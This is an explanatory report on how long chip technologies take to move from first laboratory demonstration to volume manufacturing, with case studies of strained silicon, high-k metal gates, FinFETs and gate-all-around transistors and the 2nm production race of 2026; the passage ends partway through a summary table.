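# How long new chip technologies take to get from laboratory demonstration to volume manufacturing

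## What counts as a first demonstration, and what counts as volume manufacturing?

A new chip technology usually takes years, and often a decade or more, to get from the first working device in a laboratory to production in large numbers. The technology may be a new material, a new transistor shape, a way of stacking memory or a machine for printing patterns on silicon. The group that publishes the first working device is often not the one that later sells millions of chips that depend on it. The technology affects computing only once those chips are sold, so knowing how long this usually takes helps readers judge when a newly reported chip might matter.

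The measured time from demonstration to volume manufacturing depends on how the start and end are defined. The start could be a patent, a single device on a laboratory bench or the first device that a factory could copy. The end could be a box of samples, a press launch or production of a million chips a month. Different choices can give answers for the same technology that differ by a factor of five.

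### Transistors, wafers, nodes and yield

A digital chip consists mostly of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, from a source at one end to a drain at the other. A gate sits over the channel, and its voltage turns the current on or off. Electrons carry the current in an NMOS transistor, while holes, which are gaps where an electron is missing and which behave like positive charges, carry it in a PMOS transistor. Almost all digital chips use CMOS technology, which combines the two types.

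Chip factories, called fabs, build many chips side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it up. A 300 mm wafer can give more than twice as many chips as the older 200 mm size, according to Intel's 2003 annual report. Some chips on every wafer fail, since a speck of dust or a slightly misplaced line can ruin one, and the share that work is called the yield. In *Semiconductor Technology ITRS Roadmap*, Alan Allan of Intel calculated that a 300 mm wafer holds 430 chips of 140 square millimeters each, so a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month with a total yield of 70% produces about 6 million good chips a month. At a yield of 7%, the same fab would have about the same costs but a tenth of the output. A laboratory can publish a result from the only working device on a wafer, but a fab needs enough working chips per wafer to cover its costs.

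A process node is a named generation of manufacturing process, such as 90 nm or 2 nm. The names once roughly matched a measurement. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a 15-year forecast that experts from five chip-making regions wrote together, tied the node to half the distance between neighboring metal lines on a memory chip. Companies' own names gradually stopped following any such rule. The 90 nm process that Intel (2002) announced had transistor gates 50 nm long. Its 22 nm process of 2011 had gates of 26 nm, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*, and the Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told the magazine that the node number "had by then absolutely no meaning." IEEE Spectrum also pointed out that nothing in a 7 nm chip is that small. The names are now useful for little beyond putting one company's processes in order.

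### The events on the clock

The earliest possible starting point is the idea, which may be recorded in a patent or a theoretical paper. It is a poor point to measure from, because decades can pass before anyone has a reason or the tools to try the idea.

The *first demonstration* is the first published working device or pattern that shows the principle. Its makers can use any materials and methods that work, including an exotic wafer or a process step that takes all day. The later *manufacturable demonstration* is the first working device whose form and process steps a production line could adopt. Choosing that device takes judgment, and two careful people may pick different years. Its date is still often more useful, because it separates the years spent looking for a practical version from the years spent putting that version into a factory.

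*Commitment* is the point at which a manufacturer fixes the technology into a planned production process. Tool orders and product designs then start to depend on it, and backing out becomes expensive. Around the same time, manufacturers make *test chips*, complete chips that test the new process before any product exists. These are usually SRAM, a simple kind of memory, because its cells form a regular grid and engineers can locate a failed cell by its address. Intel (2002) announced its first working 90 nm test chips, which were SRAM, in March of that year. The largest held 52 megabits, with 330 million transistors in 109 square millimeters.

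After that, a *first product* ships to a paying customer. The press launch can come before or after this first shipment.

*Volume manufacturing* is production for sale in large numbers and at commercial yield, which excludes samples, pilot runs and launches. The threshold for "large numbers" is a convention. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defines the year of production as the year when shipments of a product first exceed 10,000 units a month from a site with production tooling, provided that a second company begins production within three months. Allan adds that both the process and the product must have passed qualification. A product qualifies when customers have tested samples and approved them for shipment, which can take one to twelve months.

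Ten thousand chips a month is very little. In Allan's example, a new fab's output grows from about 6,000 chips a month to 6 million in nine to twelve months. This growth is called the *ramp*. A technology can therefore be "in production" by the roadmap's rule while its output is about a thousandth of what one full fab can make.

Companies can ignore the rule and declare the date themselves. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in making advanced chips, began volume production of its 2 nm chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025). The company's announcement, reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, was a single sentence on its website that gave the quarter but no quantity. Readers can also mistake a process's introduction for the start of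 manufacturing. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists a process named N4X as "introduced" in 2021, with volume production from 2024.

The last event is *adoption by the rest of the industry*, when most manufacturers use the technology routinely. The ITRS rule partly includes this in the production date by requiring a second company. It seems better to keep the two separate, since a single firm can produce a technology in very large numbers.

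### From research to the factory

Inside a large manufacturer, these events follow from how the company divides the work. Mark Bohr, a senior fellow at Intel who helped develop its 90 nm process, described four stages at the company in *The Invention of Uniaxial Strained Silicon Transistors at Intel* (January 2007): research, pathfinding, development and manufacturing. The Components Research group explores options several years before a factory might use them. For each new node, some of its members join engineers from the development organization in a temporary Pathfinding group, which picks out the promising options. The development organization, Portland Technology Development, then decides which features go into the node, combines them into one working process and runs that process at medium volume before handing it to the high-volume fabs.

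Intel had run this pipeline on a two-year cycle since the mid-1990s, so a good idea that came too late for one node had to wait for the next. According to Bohr, his colleagues had learned by 1999 that a thicker layer of silicon nitride over an NMOS transistor raised its current by about 10%. Intel's 0.13-micron process already included a thinner version of the layer, but the engineers judged it too late to change the thickness, so the improvement went into the 90 nm process instead.

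*American Semiconductor Research*, a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, and the Boston Consulting Group, describes five phases of research and development across the industry. An innovation has to pass through all five before it is commercially useful, from basic research through prototyping and piloting to scaling. Companies and governments collaborate fairly freely on basic research because no product is yet at stake. Closer to volume production, the work moves inside individual firms and costs more. Many candidates fail during prototyping and piloting, which the association calls "the valley of death." For those that survive, the financial risk of scaling can be orders of magnitude larger still. It takes many initial bets to get one or two innovations into volume production.

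The full lag can be measured only for technologies that reached volume manufacturing, and most laboratory devices never do. We therefore can't predict from past lags alone how long a new technology will take, because it may never get there.

### Strained silicon

Strained silicon shows how much the measured time from laboratory to factory can depend on which events count as the first demonstration and as volume manufacturing. The technique makes transistors faster without making them smaller, and nearly every advanced chip of the later 2000s used it.

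Engineers stretch or compress the silicon crystal in the channel, which changes the spacing of its atoms by about 1%. Electrons and holes then have higher mobility, meaning they reach a higher speed in a given electric field. The transistor therefore carries more current when it is on and switches faster at the same gate length.

Intel's *Strained Transistors* explains where the gain comes from. A carrier accelerates differently in a crystal than in empty space, and physicists describe the difference with an "effective mass". A carrier with a lower effective mass speeds up more readily. Electrons in silicon can occupy six groups of states. In a standard transistor, two of these groups have a low effective mass in the direction of the current and the other four have a high one. Strain lowers the energy of the two low-mass groups relative to the other four, so electrons move into the low-mass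 groups. The split in energy also reduces scattering, the collisions that knock carriers off course. In PMOS transistors, compression along the channel changes the energy levels so that holes have a lower effective mass in the direction they travel.

Chipmakers strain the silicon in two ways. *Biaxial* strain stretches it in both directions along the wafer's surface. They grow a fairly thick layer of silicon-germanium over the whole wafer and a thin layer of silicon on top. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the lower layer has wider atomic spacing, and the silicon above stretches to match it. *Uniaxial* strain acts only along the direction of the current, and chipmakers apply it to each transistor separately on an ordinary wafer. For PMOS, plugs of silicon-germanium replace the source and drain and squeeze the channel between them. For NMOS, a cap of silicon nitride over the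 transistor stretches the channel.

Biaxial strain came before uniaxial strain. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Usage of strained silicon for high-speed transistors* (2019) dates research on strained channels from around 1992. At Stanford, Welser, Hoyt and Gibbons (1994), in *Electron mobility enhancement in strained-Si n-type metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors*, reported NMOS devices with 80% higher electron mobility at room temperature than unstrained ones. Six years later Rim, Hoyt and Gibbons (2000), in *Fabrication and Analysis of Deep Submicron Strained-Si N-MOSFET's*, still found a gain of 75% in much smaller transistors. The museum gives rough mobility gains for electrons of about 25% with uniaxial strain and 60% with biaxial strain, and for holes of about 50% with either.

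Yet the uniaxial method won because the special wafers for biaxial strain cost more and nobody could completely rid them of crystal defects, according to the museum. Bohr adds that the biaxial approach did little for the current in PMOS transistors and had several process problems that had kept it out of high-volume manufacturing. Bohr was on the winning side, but the museum's account is consistent with his. The 1994 Stanford devices also show why "manufacturable" is a judgment call, since their makers used standard fabrication techniques for the transistor itself but the wafer underneath was the problem.

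Intel developed its version partly by accident. In the 1990s its researchers put silicon-germanium into the source and drain of PMOS transistors to lower their electrical resistance, not to create strain. By 1999 these transistors were carrying more current than the engineers' models could explain. The Los Angeles Times' *Speed of Chips Accelerates With Unwitting Discovery* (2004) gives slightly later dates. It says the team expected an improvement of about 10%, saw up to 30% in the summer of 2000 and had identified strain as the cause by the end of that year. So in 1999 Intel had a strained transistor that could be manufactured, but apparently did not yet know that it was strained.

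In the first half of 2001 the engineers combined the PMOS and NMOS methods, and their test chips gave the first yield results. By the middle of the year they were convinced, and Intel committed to using uniaxial strain in its 90 nm process. The 52-megabit test chip followed in February 2002. In August 2002 Intel promised volume manufacturing in 2003, with a processor code-named Prescott due in the second half of that year.

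The start of volume manufacturing is less clear. Hachman (2004) reported in *Intel Reports Record Revenue* that Intel made "revenue shipments" of Prescott and a laptop chip in the fourth quarter of 2003 without formally launching either. Intel launched Prescott on February 2, 2004, and already described the process as high-volume in its press release (Intel, 2004). In its first-quarter results, Intel (2004) told investors that it had "ramped our 90 nm process into high volume" during the quarter. First shipment, launch and volume thus fell within about half a year, which is unusually close.

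| Starting event | Date | Years to first paid shipments (late 2003) | Years to high-volume production (early 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on strained channels begins | about 1992 | about 11 | about 12 |
| Stanford group publishes strained NMOS transistors | March 1994 | between 9 and 10 | about 10 |
| Intel's silicon-germanium PMOS transistors show higher current | 1999 | about 4 | about 5 |
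| Intel commits its 90 nm process to uniaxial strain | mid-2001 | a little over 2 | about 2½ |
| Intel makes its 52-megabit test chip | February 2002 | under 2 | about 2 |

Counted to the first products in 2003, then, strained silicon took about eleven years, four years or two. (Moving the end to early 2004 adds only a few months. It looks like a whole year in some rows because the sources date those starts only to the year.)

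All three figures are correct, but they start from different points. Eleven years is the time from the first serious work on the effect to chips on sale, including most of a decade spent on a version that lost out to another. Four years is the time from a practical version, and two years is roughly what a very capable manufacturer needed once it had decided to go ahead. For a new laboratory result, eleven years is the relevant figure. The two-year figure applies only when the technology is already in a manufacturer's plan, and it is the one readers will tend to get from a company's own announcements.

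Publication dates can also distort the measured lag. Intel revealed in August 2002 that its process used strain, but for competitive reasons it did not disclose the uniaxial method until a conference in December 2003. Chips were already on sale that quarter, so counting from the first paper on Intel's method to the first product would give a lag of about zero. Universities publish earlier in a technology's development than companies do, so a lag measured from an academic paper will usually look longer than one measured from a corporate paper, even if the engineering took equally long.

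The date of volume manufacturing also depends on how it is defined. IBM, which had published on strained silicon for more than a decade, told the Los Angeles Times that it too had begun shipping such chips in the fourth quarter of 2003, but it would not identify the chips or the customers. IBM would count as the second company the ITRS requires only if those shipments were large enough. Otherwise, the roadmap's production date would depend on another firm, and AMD did not expect to sell processors with a significant degree of strain until 2005 or 2006. General adoption took longer. In early 2007 Bohr wrote that virtually every major chip company had published plans to copy the technique. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) described strained silicon as "widely used" in manufacturing, along with two later changes to the transistor, high-k metal gates and multigate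 designs.

A lag is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows which two events it runs between. From here on, this report gives the starting event for each lag, along with its year and who achieved it. The lag ends at the start of volume manufacturing unless the text names a different event.

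## How long did high-k metal gates, FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors take?

Strained silicon changed the crystal in the transistor's channel and little else. Chipmakers later made three bigger changes. In 2007 Intel replaced the insulator and the gate with new materials, a combination known as high-k metal gates. In 2011 it raised the channel into a thin upright fin, which gives the FinFET its name. Since 2022 manufacturers have been moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side.

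Engineers developed all three to reduce leakage, which is current that flows when or where it should not. A chip with billions of leaky transistors runs hot and drains a battery even when idle. High-k metal gates took about eleven years from the start of an open-ended search to mass production. The FinFET took 22 years from its first working device, and the gate-all-around transistor took about 34.

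### High-k metal gates

The gate has to act on the channel without touching it, so a thin insulating layer separates the two. For about forty years that layer was silicon dioxide. The gate and the channel work like the two plates of a capacitor: a voltage on one draws charge into the other, and more charge in the channel means more current. The capacitance per unit of area is

*C* / *A* = *k* ε₀ / *t*

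where *t* is the thickness of the insulator and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The dielectric constant, *k*, measures how strongly the charges inside the insulator respond to an electric field. It is 1 for a vacuum and about 3.9 for silicon dioxide. As long as engineers kept the same material, the only way to raise the capacitance was to make the layer thinner.

Chipmakers thinned the gate insulator for decades. *The High-k Solution*, an October 2007 account by Bohr, Chau and two other Intel engineers involved, traces the layer from about 100 nm down to 1.2 nm, or five atoms, in Intel's 90 nm process of 2003. An electron behaves partly like a wave that describes where it is likely to be. When the layer is narrower than the wave, the electron has a real chance of appearing on the far side, even without the energy to get over the barrier. Physicists call this tunneling. Electrons had begun to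 leak through the gate insulator in the chips of 2001, and the leakage was about 100 times as strong in those of 2003. According to Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008), it approached 100 amperes per square centimeter as the thickness neared 1 nm. Intel kept the layer at 1.2 nm for its next process, 65 nm, because it could not safely make it thinner.

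A material with six times the *k* of silicon dioxide can be six times as thick and still give the same capacitance, so 7.2 nm of it could replace 1.2 nm of silicon dioxide. Tunneling falls very steeply with thickness, so the thicker layer would nearly eliminate the leakage.

Metal gates and metal-oxide insulators were both old ideas. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments told Physics Today that some of the early transistors of the 1960s had aluminum gates, and researchers in that decade also tried aluminum oxide as the insulator. The industry settled on silicon dioxide with a gate of polysilicon, which is silicon made of many small crystals. Polysilicon was easier to work with, it formed a clean interface with the oxide, and engineers could adjust its properties by adding impurities. Counting from the 1960s gives a lag of about forty years, but for most of that time nobody had any reason to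 replace materials that worked so well.

In the mid-1990s, chipmakers saw that the gate insulator would soon be too few atoms thick to thin any further, which gave them a reason to replace it. Intel began its internal research around 1996. Bell Labs and IBM had their own secret programs, Steven Hillenius of the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry body that funds university work, told Physics Today. After the industry's 1997 roadmap drew attention to the problem, the Semiconductor Research Corporation and the consortium SEMATECH paid for a shared research center at North Carolina State University, where researchers from 14 universities tested hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate. Carlton Osburn, who directed the center, says it played a pivotal part in identifying the hafnium oxides as the best candidates.

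Intel's engineers made little progress in the first two years. They tested oxides of aluminum, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, along with some related compounds. To save time, they built simple capacitors instead of full transistors and repeatedly charged and discharged them. With every material, the results drifted from one cycle to the next because charge was getting trapped between the insulator and the electrode. This drift would make a transistor unusable, since it has to switch at the same voltage every time.

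The cause turned out to be the method used to deposit the film. Both methods Intel was using left surfaces that were very smooth by ordinary standards but still had tiny pockets where charge could get trapped. The engineers switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the wafer's surface until a single layer of atoms covers it, then stops because there is nothing left to react with. The operators pump the gas out and let in a second gas, which reacts with the first layer and stops in the same way. Repeating the cycle builds the film one layer of atoms at a time. Hafnium and zirconium films made this way behaved far more steadily.

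When engineers put the new films into transistors, they ran into two more problems. The transistors needed more voltage to turn on than they should have, an effect known as Fermi-level pinning. Once the transistors were on, electrons moved slowly through the channel. This happened because the charges in a high-k material, which make it useful by shifting easily in an electric field, also vibrate. The vibrations spread into the silicon below and scatter the electrons.

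Bohr and colleagues traced both faults to interactions between the polysilicon gate and the new insulator. Simulations by Intel and others suggested that a gate with a much higher density of electrons would screen the channel from the vibrations. A metal holds hundreds of times more electrons than polysilicon, and it also bonds better with the high-k film, which fixed the pinning. Because the new insulator worked only with a new gate, the project had to change two materials instead of one.

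Intel needed three new materials, a high-k insulator and two gate metals, because NMOS and PMOS transistors need different metals. The voltage at which a transistor turns on depends on the gate's work function, roughly the energy of an electron in the gate compared with one in the channel. Engineers could set the work function of polysilicon by choosing its impurities. No plain metal had the right work function for either type of transistor, so Intel had to learn to alter the work functions of metals. It was still keeping the recipes secret in 2007.

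Heat was also a problem. Chipmakers normally build the gate first, fire impurities into the silicon on either side of it to form the source and drain, and then heat the wafer to repair the damage. Polysilicon survives this heat, but many metals do not. Intel chose a "gate-last" sequence, which uses a temporary gate during the hot steps and replaces it with metal afterwards. Many competitors thought this changed the manufacturing process too much and would probably be too expensive. Bohr told Physics Today that the new process as a whole added only about 3% to the cost of a wafer. A third approach, which turned the polysilicon gate into a metal compound after the heating, looked simpler than building a metal gate first or last, but nearly everyone had given up on it by late 2006.

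In mid-2003, Intel made its first NMOS and PMOS transistors that combined a high-k insulator with metal gates. It built them at a development fab in Oregon using its three-year-old 130 nm process, so this first demonstration was already close to manufacturable. Intel (2003) announced the result that November, reporting leakage through the insulator more than 100 times lower than with silicon dioxide. The company called the technology "an option" for its 45 nm process, as early as 2007.

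The two types of transistor had not yet been made together on one wafer, and nobody knew the yield or how long the chips would last. The development team worked on those questions for about a year. By late 2004 it was convinced, and Intel committed its whole next generation of processors to the new transistors. Intel made the first fully working test chips, SRAMs with more than a billion transistors each, in January 2006. Working processors followed in January 2007, volume manufacturing began in the second half of that year, and the first product went on sale in November.

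The target set in 2003 was therefore met four years later. The forecast was impressive, although the company controlled its own schedule and had hedged the announcement. Its leakage figure was less accurate: the announcement gave a 100-fold reduction in gate leakage, while the new materials cut it by more than a factor of ten in the finished process. The two figures may be based on different comparisons, or the engineers may have given up some of the reduction to gain speed from a thinner layer.

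Other companies took longer than they had planned. In early 2008, IBM's alliance intended to deliver high-k metal gate chips by 2009, at the 32 nm node, and Texas Instruments was aiming for 2008 or 2009. GlobalFoundries, which was part of the IBM group and made AMD's processors, reached volume in 2011, about four years after Intel, as did TSMC with its 28 nm process. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, judged that year that Intel had been a node ahead of everyone. Intel was the first to combine high-k materials with metal gates in processors, but the Japanese company NEC had already used high-k technology in some custom chips at 55 nm.

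### FinFETs

High-k insulators stopped current from leaking through the gate, but current could still leak along the channel, from source to drain, while the transistor was supposed to be off. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. The voltages of the drain and the silicon underneath also affect the channel. These effects are negligible in a long channel, but in a very short one the drain can pull current through the silicon a little below the surface, where the gate has the least control.

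In IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011), Chenming Hu, the Berkeley professor who led the group that developed the FinFET, compared the transistor's channel to a garden hose on a soggy lawn. Ten pairs of hands can press a long hose shut, but when the hose is so short that only one finger fits on it, pressing from above just pushes it into the mud. Pinching it from both sides solves the problem.

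In a FinFET, the channel is a narrow ridge of silicon, called a fin, and the gate covers both sides and the top. If the fin is thin enough, the gate controls all of the silicon in it, leaving no deeper region for current to leak through. Engineers call such a transistor fully depleted because the gate can clear the mobile charge from the fin's whole thickness. Bohr and Mistry (2011) explain in *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology* that the current then drops more steeply as the gate voltage falls. Designers can use this to reduce leakage or to run the chip at a lower voltage.

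The second option is more valuable than it sounds because a chip's switching power rises with the square of its voltage. Supply voltages used to shrink along with transistors, from 2.5 volts at 250 nm to 1.8 at 180 nm and 1.3 at 130 nm. Continuing that trend would have meant 0.9 volts at 90 nm, but leakage forced the industry to use 1.2. By 45 nm it was using 0.9 volts, twice what the trend would have given, which quadrupled the switching power.

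DELTA, which Digh Hisamoto and three colleagues at Hitachi presented in 1989, is usually considered the first transistor of this shape. That date is partly a matter of choice, because DELTA had forerunners including a "trench transistor" that Texas Instruments studied in the mid-1980s and a device with gates on three sides that Toshiba made in 1987. DELTA drew attention from specialists, but flat transistors could still be improved for many generations, and nobody put DELTA into production.

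The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then asked for proposals for transistors smaller than 25 nm, at a time when the industry was making them at 250 nm. Hu dates the call to 1996, but *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005* (O'Reagan and Fleming, 2018), a history based on interviews and patent records, dates it to 1997. Fabian Pease, who headed the program, wanted to find out whether "whiz-bang physics" would have to replace the ordinary silicon transistor. He received ten to twelve proposals, all for smaller versions of the ordinary transistor.

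Hu's colleague Jeffrey Bokor had heard about the program from Pease. After Hu and Bokor met with a third professor, Tsu-Jae King, Hu wrote a proposal with two designs, the FinFET and a flat transistor in an extremely thin film of silicon on top of an insulator. The group won the contract in 1997 and reported NMOS FinFETs in 1998 and PMOS FinFETs in 1999.

Hu claims that these papers provided a way to make the transistor manufacturable and evidence that it would keep working down to 10 nm. The first claim is plausible but debatable. In 2004 Samsung built fins directly on ordinary silicon wafers, as Intel later did in production, so a stricter measure of the time from manufacturable design to volume production could start that year.

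Both of Berkeley's designs, the FinFET and the other, went onto the industry's roadmap in 2002. The other design needed wafers with an almost perfectly even silicon film about 5 nm thick, which no company could supply when Hu proposed it. The French wafer maker Soitec announced that it could do so only around 2009. Bohr and Mistry estimated that such wafers added about 10% to the cost of the whole process, compared with 2–3% for fins. The FinFET, which worked on a standard wafer, reached mass production first, as the standard-wafer version of strained silicon had.

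### Hu's forecast

Intel invited the Berkeley group to its California site within a couple of months of the 1999 paper and had Hu at its Oregon site twice in 2000. Hu later recalled in an interview that people in Oregon had asked him how long the idea would take to get into production, and he had said about ten years. Intel announced the technology in May 2011, a few days before the interview and about a year later than Hu had estimated.

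Few forecasts of this kind turn out as well as Hu's, but some caution seems right before concluding that an inventor can see ten years ahead. The only evidence for the forecast is Hu's own memory, and people remember good predictions better than bad ones. The date was also easier to work out than it may seem. Hu thought that flat transistors would fail somewhere below 25 nm, and the industry was shrinking its chips on a regular schedule. Intel's two-year cycle brought it to the 22 nm process, with its 26 nm gates, in 2011. Anyone who trusted both the limit and the schedule would have expected the industry to need a replacement around 2010. Whether or not Hu reasoned this way, the forecast depended heavily on when flat transistors would stop working at smaller sizes, so it is weaker evidence of how long the work on fins took.

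Intel announced a transistor with a gate on three sides, which it named "tri-gate", in September 2002. According to Semiconductor Digest's account of a talk by Bohr, Intel chose the design for production only in 2008, six years later. By then it was clear that, at 22 nm, fins would outperform flat transistors by enough to justify the effort.

The main obstacle to manufacturing FinFETs was making the fins. A fin has to be only a half to a third as wide as the gate is long, which makes it the finest feature on the chip, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started*. Intel's first fins were 8 nm wide and 34 nm tall. The lithography machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 193 nm and could not print lines that thin. Engineers instead printed wider strips, coated them with a thin film and etched the film away everywhere except on the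 sides of each strip. Removing the strip left two narrow lines, whose width was set by the thickness of the film instead of by the light. These lines served as the mask for etching the fins.

The height and width also had to be nearly identical across billions of fins, since any variation changes how a transistor behaves. Hu thought the effect on circuit design was an even bigger limitation. Intel had an advantage here because its designers and process engineers worked for the same company.

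Intel showed an SRAM test chip with 2.9 billion tri-gate transistors in September 2009. Bohr and Mistry promised production in the second half of 2011, and later that year Bohr said Intel was nearly ready to start in the fourth quarter. The processors, code-named Ivy Bridge, went on sale in April 2012. Production therefore began 22 years after Hitachi's device, and the first sale came slightly later.

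### The people who carried the idea

O'Reagan and Fleming asked why this design succeeded when other groups had patented very similar ones. They built a tool that draws networks of inventors from US patents. It links people who appear on the same patent, then adds their other co-inventors, then those people's co-inventors, and so on.

The networks around two prolific IBM inventors, who led IBM's part of the same DARPA program, stayed almost entirely inside the company. The Berkeley group's network, by contrast, was one of the few links between clusters of inventors at IBM, AMD, Micron and Intel. O'Reagan and Fleming had expected many connections between Berkeley and these firms, but were still surprised by how central the group was.

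Individual careers account for much of this. Hisamoto, who had built DELTA at Hitachi, joined the Berkeley team on leave from the company soon after the proposal was submitted, and helped conceive and make the test devices. At least eighteen students, postdoctoral researchers and industrial visitors made significant contributions, and several went on to jobs in the industry, taking with them practical knowledge that papers and patents leave out. Hu was chief technology officer of TSMC from 2001 to 2004.

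The central paradox of the FinFET, according to O'Reagan and Fleming, is that it was a breakthrough largely because it was not too radical. It had a new shape but was otherwise an ordinary silicon transistor, so the industry could keep most of its equipment and know-how. Even so, some of Intel's competitors told the New York Times in 2011 that the company might be making a disastrous gamble.

I would not read too much into the maps themselves.

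 O'Reagan and Fleming cite an estimate, from a study of MIT, that patents account for only about a tenth of the technology that passes from a university to companies. The maps show that the Berkeley group was well placed to spread the idea, but they cannot show that its position made adoption any faster. TSMC is an awkward case here. It employed the FinFET's best-known inventor for three years, yet it kept flat transistors at the node where Intel switched. (Hu believes the board probably did not know about the FinFET when it made the appointment.)

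Samsung and TSMC both adopted FinFETs at the next node, labeled 14 or 16 nm, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Both were in volume production by 2015, three to four years after Intel.

### Gate-all-around transistors

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate covers all four sides of the channel, compared with three in a FinFET. This design is older than the FinFET. A Toshiba team demonstrated it in 1988, a year before DELTA, but it reached production eleven years after the FinFET.

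Toshiba's device was an upright pillar of silicon with the gate wrapped around it, so the current ran vertically. This did not match chipmakers' circuit layouts, which place the source, gate and drain side by side. The version that eventually went into factories lies flat, with several thin sheets of silicon stacked with gaps between them and the gate filling the gaps. Samsung researchers published a transistor of this kind in 2003. In 2017 IBM, working with Samsung and GlobalFoundries, showed a version with wide "nanosheets" and presented it as the basis for a 5 nm process. The 2017 device seems the best candidate for the manufacturable demonstration.

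The manufacturing steps help explain why the flat version had to come later. The factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer and cuts the stack into fins. It then puts a temporary gate across them and forms the source and drain. After removing the temporary gate, it etches away the silicon-germanium with a chemical that barely etches the silicon, leaving silicon sheets suspended between the source and drain. Atomic layer deposition then coats every surface of each sheet with a high-k insulator and then with metal, in gaps only around ten nanometers high.

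Gate-all-around manufacturing depends almost entirely on earlier technologies. Chipmakers learned to grow silicon-germanium in mass production for strained silicon, to use temporary gates and atomic layer deposition for high-k metal gates, and to cut tall, thin stacks for FinFETs. No processor production line used any of these steps in 1988. The 34 years after Toshiba's device therefore include the time these other technologies took to mature.

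Chipmakers also had no need for gate-all-around transistors while fins kept improving. Fins eventually stopped getting much thinner. Intel's were 8 nm wide at the 22 nm node and 7 nm wide in the process it announced in 2017, while their height grew from 34 to 46 nm. A transistor must also have a whole number of fins, so a designer who wants slightly more current has to add an entire fin. With nanosheets, designers can adjust the width to suit the circuit.

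Samsung announced in June 2022 that it had begun initial production of gate-all-around chips at its 3 nm node. TSMC kept FinFETs at 3 nm and switched to gate-all-around at 2 nm, where it declared volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Intel began selling chips from its first gate-all-around process, 18A, around the end of 2025. The process also introduced power wiring on the back of the wafer.

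### Production in late 2026

TSMC is far ahead. Its first 2 nm revenue came in the second quarter of 2026 (Li, 2026, *TSMC 2Q26 profit surges 77% to a record on AI demand*), about half a year after the declared start of volume production. The process brought in 3% of the quarter's US$40.2 billion revenue, or roughly US$1.2 billion, while 3 nm chips brought in 30%, according to Huxiu's *台积电2026年Q2营收402亿美元超预期，毛利率67.7%但AI叙事难满意* (2026). AMD's MI450 AI accelerator was among the first 2 nm products.

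By July, TSMC's 2 nm process was in volume manufacturing on any reasonable definition. One plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*. The full fab in Allan's example is the same size. TSMC expected record third-quarter revenue of at least US$44.6 billion, which Chen (2026), in *TSMC eyes record quarter*, attributed partly to the steep growth in 2 nm output. TSMC also raised its planned investment for the year from US$52–56 billion to US$60–64 billion, and Huxiu expected most of the second-half spending to go on 2 nm capacity.

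Intel is making 18A chips in quantity but has spent much of 2026 improving yield and cutting costs. In July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that Intel was producing up to 15,000 wafers a month at both of its sites and had resolved the earlier variation between wafers. In October, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Intel had cut the cost of the process by 40%, but that its manufacturing business was still losing money, with a loss of US$1.9 billion. The yield reached 70% in November, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026).

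Samsung started more than three years before either of them and is still trying to show that its yields are competitive. In July 2026 it finished designing its version of Tesla's AI5 chip, which it will make with a 2 nm process at a new fab in Taylor, Texas (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). Three months later, Liang (2026) argued in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that the company's hopes of catching up with TSMC depended on competitive yields and steady output at that site. Samsung's best opportunity may be the shortage of TSMC's 2 nm capacity, which has reportedly led Amazon and Google to consider Samsung as a manufacturer (Lee, 2026, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*).

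This makes it uncertain when gate-all-around transistors reached volume manufacturing. Samsung was certainly the first to start production, but volume manufacturing also requires a commercial yield, and four years later customers still doubt Samsung's. A strict definition would use TSMC's start in late 2025 instead, which adds more than three years to the total.

### The first manufacturer and its followers

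The next large manufacturer followed the first after about four years for high-k metal gates, three to four years for FinFETs, and a little over three years for gate-all-around transistors. These are only three cases, all involving the same few companies, but a customer who cannot buy from the first manufacturer should probably expect a similar wait. Being first also does not guarantee a lasting lead. Intel was first with high-k metal gates and FinFETs but reached gate-all-around production years after Samsung. TSMC was not first with any of the three, and it now makes more advanced chips than any other company.

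The time from commitment to volume manufacturing was also steady, at about three years for both of Intel's changes, slightly longer than for strained silicon. Almost all of the difference between the technologies was in the time before commitment.

The table gives each lag up to the first manufacturer's start of production and up to the next large manufacturer's. Those dates are late 2007 and 2011 for high-k metal gates, late 2011 and 2015 for FinFETs, and mid-2022 and late 2025 for gate-all-around transistors. Rows measured from a company's commitment have no second figure, because a commitment binds only the company that makes it.

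| Technology | Starting event | Date | Years to first manufacturer | Years to next large manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates | Intel begins its search for a new insulator | about 1996 | about 11 | about 15 |
| High-k metal gates | Intel makes working transistors with both new materials | mid-2003 | a little over 4 | about 8 |
| High-k metal gates | Intel commits its 45 nm process | late 2004 | about 3 | – |
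| FinFET | Hitachi presents DELTA | 1989 | 22 | about 25 |
| FinFET | Berkeley group publishes NMOS and PMOS FinFETs | 1998 and 1999 | 12 or 13 | 15 or 16 |
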